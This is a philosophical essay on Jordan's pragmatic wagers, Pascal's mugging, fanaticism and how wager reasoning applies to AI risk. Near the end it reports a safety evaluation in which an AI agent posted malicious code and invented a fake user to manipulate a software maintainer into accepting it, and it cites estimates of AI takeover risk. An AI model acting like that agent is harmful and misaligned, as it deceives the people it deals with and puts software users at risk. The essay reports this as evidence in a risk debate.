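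A different defence appeals to loyalty. Someone with deep roots in a Jewish community may find conversion to Christianity unthinkable, and may be blameless for considering only Judaism and a secular life. By the same reasoning, a Muslim or a Sikh would have a separate wager. This explains why a real person might choose between only two options, but it does not apply to someone without such roots. It also does not make the other gods less likely, so a blameless person could still be making a bad bet.

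### A god who favours sceptics

Under the likelier-act rule, or in the finite wager, Jordan needs the sceptics' god only to be less probable than the traditional one, not to have a probability of zero. Duncan agrees, and rejects the common version of the many-gods objection, in which any positive probability for such a god is enough to defeat Pascal's wager.

The remaining dispute is over which god is more probable. In his 2008 review, Duncan argued that Jordan was wrong to put the sceptics' god in the same class as the god of the pavement cracks. If God gave people reason but no decisive evidence that he exists, he might well look favourably on those who used their reason and withheld belief, but there is no similar explanation for why he would care about pavement cracks.

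Duncan's 2018 chapter compares the sceptics' god, who rewards people for respecting the evidence, with a god who saves only Christians. The Christian god has the support of scripture, though Duncan considers the New Testament very weak evidence. Duncan finds both gods morally objectionable because they refuse salvation to people whose beliefs are innocent. Quinn argues that God owes nobody infinite bliss. Duncan replies that a teacher who gives sweets to every child except the one with red hair acts arbitrarily, even though no child was owed a sweet. He thinks the sceptics' god is less objectionable, since respecting the evidence is at least a kind of virtue. He puts the probability of each god at a small fraction of one per cent, and thinks nobody can judge such small differences well enough to rank the two.

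A reader who gives more weight to the New Testament can rank them, and Duncan says little to change that reader's mind. The ecumenical wager is weaker because it needs either a god who saves theists of every kind or a set of exclusive gods who together outweigh the sceptics' god. Duncan points out that a god who saves all theists loses most of the support of Christian scripture, which does not describe God as doing so.

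### The Jamesian wager

Jordan believes he can answer the many-gods objection, but in 2006 he preferred an argument that would work even if he could not. He took it from William James, who wrote that religious believers are "better off even now". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordan distinguishes arguments in which belief benefits people only if it is true from arguments in which it benefits them whether or not it is true. Pascal's calculation is of the first kind, and Jordan reads James's argument as the second.

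Jordan's version depends on what he calls the Next Best Thing rule. Under this rule, one should choose an act if its worst outcome is at least as good as any rival's worst outcome, its best outcome is at least as good as any rival's best, and it does better in every other case. The table below simplifies the one in his 2008 essay. B, U and O are the finite values of each kind of life if naturalism is true, by which Jordan means that no god of any kind exists.

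| | The God of theism exists | Naturalism is true | A deviant deity exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | B | Salvation lost |
| Believe in neither | Salvation lost | U | ∞ |
| Believe in the deviant deity | Salvation lost | O | ∞ |

The best outcome in every row is infinite, and if losing salvation is equally bad in each case, the worst outcomes also tie. Belief in God is then the right choice if B is greater than both U and O. The argument now depends entirely on whether belief makes a person better off in a world without God.

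The rule's recommendation does not depend on how probable each god is. Suppose the God of theism has a probability of 0.001, naturalism 0.499 and the deviant deity 0.5. Suppose also that salvation is worth 1,000,000 units and that belief adds 10 units to a life if naturalism is true. The rule still recommends belief, even though the expected reward is 1,000 for belief, plus about 5 for its benefit in this life, and 500,000 for unbelief.

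Jordan can reply that the Next Best Thing rule is for decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, and that his wager applies only when the evidence for and against God is evenly balanced. (Duncan doubts that most philosophers think it is.) But balanced evidence about God does not determine how probable the deviant deity is. If a person can judge that this deity is less probable than God, the likelier-act rule already favours belief and the Next Best Thing rule is unnecessary. If the deity is more probable, the Next Best Thing rule is bad advice. It is useful only if the two are equally probable or the person has no idea which is more probable.

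### Whether belief pays if naturalism is true

Jordan's test is whether believers do better than others in reported life satisfaction or length of life, and no worse in either. His main source is a survey of research by Harold Koenig, Michael McCullough and David Larson. *Religion and Secular Utility* (Duncan 2013) gives the figures from the survey's 2001 edition. In 80% of the studies of religion and happiness, the researchers found at least one significant positive correlation. People who attended services at least weekly had a mortality rate 25 to 33% lower during follow-up periods of 5 to 28 years. Jordan concluded only that believers are "at least slightly" happier.

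The evidence is old, and researchers dispute it. Jordan's *Notes to Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* (2022) still relies on the 2012 edition of the same survey and on a book from 2000. In *Blind Faith* (2006), Richard Sloan accused researchers in the field of failing to allow for other causes and of changing their hypotheses after seeing the data. The mortality figures also concern attendance at services, not belief. Attendance brings company and often healthier habits, which unbelievers can find elsewhere, and people who are already ill may be less able to attend.

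Jordan answers the problem of causation with another wager. As long as nobody knows whether religion produces the benefits, he thinks it prudent to act as if it does, since there is "little if any harm in doing so". But an unbeliever who thinks a religious life takes time and money and means giving up some pleasures will not grant this. The evidence was supposed to settle whether belief leaves people worse off on balance.

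Duncan accepts the figures for the sake of argument but questions how much the happiness is worth. If naturalism is true, the believer's extra happiness comes from a false belief. Thomas Nagel described a man who is happy because he thinks he has friends, when they ridicule him behind his back. Most people would not say that he is as well off as a man with real friends. Suppose a believer has 100 units of happiness, 20 of them from religion, and an unbeliever has 97. The believer's advantage is so small that discounting the happiness from religion by 20% reverses it. The believer's total falls to 96, and the Next Best Thing rule then recommends unbelief.

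A Jamesian could ignore the afterlife and count happiness in this life both if God exists and if he does not. With even odds that God exists, the expected discount is half as large, so the believer in this example has 98 and stays ahead. Duncan also grants that good health and friendships may keep their full value even if they began with a false belief. Religious communities may be especially good at providing friendships. The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 American communes from the nineteenth century and found that 39% of the religious ones lasted 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. This is the most promising form of Jordan's argument, though it supports joining a religious community more directly than believing in God.

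Religious belief might also do society more harm than good, through war, intolerance or indifference to suffering. In his 2006 book, Jordan dismissed this possibility, arguing that social scientists have not shown it to be true. Duncan objected in a 2008 review that under uncertainty a possibility counts even if nobody has proved it, and The Philosophers' Magazine cites Saka for studies that link religion to greater well-being in individuals but lower well-being in societies. If social harm matters to the choice, the wagerer should divide the naturalism column in two, one for a world where religion does more harm than good and one for a world where it does not. Belief may do worse than unbelief in the first, and the rule would then not apply, because it requires belief to do better in every remaining case.

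Schellenberg (2008) objected in *Jordan's Jamesian Wager* that other religions bring the same benefits. Jordan's table covers non-theistic religions only if its row for the deviant deity includes all of them. One passage that Jordan quotes describes religion as good for health regardless of "race, ethnicity, nationality, or time period". Jordan replied that a person choosing a treatment for a sick relative should prefer one with experimental support to one that nobody has tested. The comparison would be fair if nobody had studied the alternatives, but the few studies of non-Western religions that Koenig and his colleagues found had similar results. Jordan also replied, correctly, that the objection gives no comfort to the naturalist, but this reply turns his argument into one for religion in general. His encyclopedia entry classes James's argument as "weak support" for theism, meaning that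 theism is one of several ways to get the benefit.

Schellenberg also thought Jordan had never properly assessed the value of life as a naturalist. Someone who expects no other world might enjoy this one more fully and feel more responsible for reducing suffering in it. Jordan answered that theism offers more hope, and that a theist who is wrong will probably never find out, while an atheist who is wrong may have reason to regret it. But hope is not the same as happiness, and the point about regret depends on an afterlife, so it cannot raise B. If the deviant deity exists, it is the theist who may have reason for regret.

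Schellenberg's most original objection is that religious benefits may not require belief. A person can have faith that a proposition is true by deciding to assent to it, picturing the world accordingly and acting on it, while recognising that the evidence is inconclusive. Such a person can pray, join a congregation and share its optimism. Schellenberg thinks this is morally better than acquiring a belief, because people who know the evidence is balanced can acquire one only by deceiving themselves about it.

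Jordan denied that self-deception is necessary, because a person can accept that God exists, act on it, and come to believe while knowing that the evidence is balanced. But accepting a proposition and acting on it is very close to what Schellenberg calls faith. If that already brings community and hope, Jordan has to explain what belief adds. In his encyclopedia entry he argues that people who regularly act as if theism is true tend to come to believe it, so those who want to hope without believing would have to keep resisting belief. This may make faith without belief hard to maintain, but it does not show that the believer is happier or healthier.

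## Small chances of vast payoffs: Pascal's mugging and AI risk

Jordan's wager is sensitive to probabilities because it gives up infinite utility, but a large enough finite payoff can still determine the result of an expected-utility calculation, even if it is very unlikely. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about such a payoff, tests whether removing infinite utility is enough to protect the wager from this problem.

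### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The number 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

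Yudkowsky was thinking about Solomonoff induction, a formal method that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in the computer program needed to describe it. But a very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Even if the probability has enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible, multiplying 3^^^^3 by it hardly makes a difference. A person would laugh at the stranger, but Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to follow such a method would let the threat override everything else.

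Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to repay him by magic, and Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected reward is 100 days and Pascal gives up one, so he expects to gain about 99 days and hands over the wallet. When Pascal mentions his doubts about infinite values, the mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite".

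The offer works only because Bostrom's Pascal places no upper limit on utility. If nothing could be worth more than a million happy days to him, the mugger's promise would be worth at most one ten-billionth of a day. But under the same limit, a finite wager that requires giving up one happy day would fail for anyone who thinks the probability that God exists is less than one in a million.

### Jordan's replies applied to the mugger

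Bostrom (1998) had earlier proposed a rule very close to Jordan's likelier-act rule in a mailing-list post, *Infinite utility*. He observed that every action has some chance of leading to eternal bliss, and suggested choosing the action with the highest chance. He concluded that Pascal could advise people to bet on the most likely god, however improbable it was.

The rule does not apply to the mugger's offer, because it breaks ties between infinite expected utilities and here there is no tie. If Pascal applied it anyway, he would have to hand over his wallet, since that is the act more likely to bring the reward.

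In 1998 Jordan proposed giving a probability of zero to any "cooked-up theology" without credible evidence. This would also dismiss the mugger, whose story seems to belong in the same class. But the mugger has given his word, and he tells Pascal that this must count for something. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, answer that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so the mugger's request for one is evidence that he lacks them. That is a good reason to lower the probability, but not to zero, and the mugger can raise his offer to compensate.

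Pascal could instead drop remote possibilities from the calculation. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that in any decision, a rational person may ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, doubt that a threshold alone gives the right answer in every case. They describe a warlord who will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger.

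Whether a possibility falls below a threshold also depends on how finely a person divides the possibilities. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any moment in the next few seconds. The chance that he does so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore the danger. A sceptic could do the same to Jordan by dividing theism into ever more specific theologies until each one falls below the threshold.

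The finite wager works much like the mugging. Jordan noted that the greater the utility of theism, the lower its probability can be without making belief a bad bet, and the mugger relies on this. He asks for the probability first and then names a reward large enough to outweigh it. A defender of the wager who decides what salvation is worth before asking how probable God is does not do this. But Hájek's version with a large finite value does follow the mugger's procedure, because Hájek sets the prize high enough to persuade the most sceptical person who will ever live. Jordan was more restrained and thought the finite wager would not persuade the most sceptical third of atheists.

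One way to resist the mugging is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), so the expected reward for any one promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds by introducing a boss who can multiply the number of people making the promise, and Pascal has to choose a formula that falls faster. He admits that his only reason for choosing it is that it lets him keep his wallet. Yudkowsky considered a more principled penalty on hypotheses that require enormous amounts of computation. But this penalty would also count against the existence of distant galaxies, since lights painted on a backdrop would require less computation.

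Hiller and Hasan prefer to turn the many-gods objection against the mugger. Some other being might give Pascal the same reward for refusing. They argue that he may ignore the mugger's offer because equally likely possibilities on the other side cancel it out, not because its probability is small. Yudkowsky had already doubted that finite possibilities would cancel exactly. On Bostrom's numbers, with 1,000 quadrillion days at stake on each side, paying is still the better bet unless the other being's reward is at least 99% as likely as the mugger's. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other. But that doesn't give him a reason to think they are equal to within 1%.

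Jordan could accept this reply without giving up the wager. He thinks a living tradition makes the traditional God more probable than invented rivals, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to favour the mugger's claim.

He could also rely on the Jamesian wager, which avoids the comparison. Paying the mugger leaves Pascal worse off if the mugger is lying, but Jordan thinks belief leaves a person better off even if naturalism is true. Someone who accepts Jordan's evidence about happiness can therefore refuse the mugger and still wager on God.

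### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Philosophers now discuss the general problem as "fanaticism". Hájek and Jackson define this as the view that, for any finite good and any positive probability, having some larger finite good with that probability is better than having the first good for certain. Suppose one donation to a malaria charity would certainly save 1,000 lives, while another donation has a one in 10,000 chance of saving a billion. The second saves 100,000 lives in expectation, but many people think the first is morally better. Fanaticism implies that if a billion lives are not enough to reverse that judgment, some larger number is.

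Fanaticism also has absurd practical consequences. Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger in a stadium might secretly have the mugger's powers, so a fanatic seems to have a reason to give wallets to strangers. But a stranger might also punish the gift, and it is hard to say whether the full calculation would favour giving.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that rejecting fanaticism also leads to problems, because anyone who does so must either be implausibly averse to risk or have circular preferences. Suppose someone is offered a series of trades, each of which makes a reward ten times larger but reduces the chance of getting it by 1%. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after about 3,700 of them the chance is below one in 10 quadrillion. A person who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades along the way or judge every trade an improvement and still prefer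 the starting point to the result.

Petra Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave them certain to lose money. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism can make the ranking of two options depend on remote events that neither option affects, including events in ancient Egypt.

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has also argued against the moderate position. A summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a person who repeatedly chooses to improve every possible outcome slightly rather than make an astronomically better outcome slightly more likely. After enough of these choices, the person can end up with a prospect they consider worse than the one they started with. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments are problems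 only for the less plausible forms of moderation, and that the others are problems for fanatics as well.

*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) surveys the arguments on both sides. In earlier work, Tarsney explored a possible middle way based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Paying the mugger does not dominate refusing, because it makes the loss of a happy day almost certain. Tarsney argued that when people are already very uncertain how well things will turn out, many ordinary gambles with higher expected value become dominant, but gambles that depend on extremely small probabilities need not. This comes closer to a principled cut-off than anything in Jordan's work, although where it falls depends on how uncertain the person already is.

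If the fanatics are right, the finite wager can apply to almost any atheist, but so can the mugger's argument. If they are wrong, the wager applies only to people who think God's existence has more than a negligible probability, which is close to the audience Jordan claimed for it in 1998.

### From global warming to AI

Jordan defended the finite wager by comparing it with an argument for precaution against global warming. He wrote that preventive steps are prudent even without conclusive evidence, because the possible harm is so great. People may dispute the argument's probabilities, but he saw "nothing objectionable in its decision-theoretic structure". The mugger's offer has the same structure, however, so the climate argument is good because of its evidence. As Hiller and Hasan point out, a single car journey might make the world slightly worse or slightly better, but harm is more likely,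 so the two chances do not cancel.

Jordan's 1998 paper does not mention AI, but others have applied Pascal's reasoning to it. Hájek and Jackson report that Derek Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (*Philosophy Now*, 2020), argued that the risks of advancing AI outweigh the benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss. Jordan's umbrella example works well against this argument. Halting AI also has some chance of leading to an infinite loss, perhaps because an advanced system would have prevented some other catastrophe. Both choices then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

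Critics more often use the comparison to dismiss concern about AI. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow described a debate with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks it is irresponsible not to guard against superhuman AI. Doctorow called this an "AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager" and asked how anyone would know they had lost the bet, given that the world had already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI. But that money went into building AI, while Bengio was asking for measures to make it safer. Doctorow doubts that current techniques will lead to intelligence, so he and Bengio disagree mainly about how likely superhuman AI is.

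The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. For *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blogger asked people working in AI safety how likely human extinction was within ten years, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%. The blogger's own guess was about 1%, roughly the share of Americans in prison. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take jobs preventing one, as the post acknowledges, so the higher figures do not represent informed opinion in general.

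Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human ratings, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Days later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

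These are personal judgments, but they rest on more evidence than the mugger's word. Christiano described a safety evaluation in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. This is far from a takeover, but it is the kind of credible evidence that Jordan found missing from invented theologies.

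Calling a probability ordinary does not show that it is correct, though. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", which pairs very high stakes with a mere 1% chance. Ignorance about AI does not justify putting the probability of catastrophe at 1%, just as ignorance about God did not justify Pascal's even odds.

A high probability of catastrophe would also not settle what one person should do. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the chance that paying makes any difference is minuscule. In Pascal's own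 table, the chance that God exists is also the chance that wagering makes a difference, because if God exists, wagering brings salvation. With AI, the chance of catastrophe can be far higher than the chance that one person's actions prevent it.

Thornley nevertheless thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to matter, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from a political leader or the head of an AI company. A commenter replied that work on AI safety might also cause a catastrophe, and Thornley agreed that this should count. If a person's career has a one in a million chance of saving eight billion lives, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million. If the same career also has a 0.9 in a million chance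 of causing the catastrophe, the expected benefit falls to 800 lives, and if that chance is above one in a million, the career does more harm than good in expectation. The chance of causing harm counts against the career, as the possibility of a god who rewards unbelief counts against belief in the finite wager.

Governments and leading AI companies can affect the outcome far more than one person can, so Christiano's estimate bears more directly on their choices. He proposed that AI developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

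The argument comes much closer to a mugging when it counts future generations. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger doesn't rely on magic and instead shows Pascal research suggesting that ten quadrillion people could still be born if humanity survives. A one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction would be worth a million lives in expectation. That population estimate may be reasonable, but nobody can measure one person's influence precisely enough to tell a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction from an equal chance of causing it.
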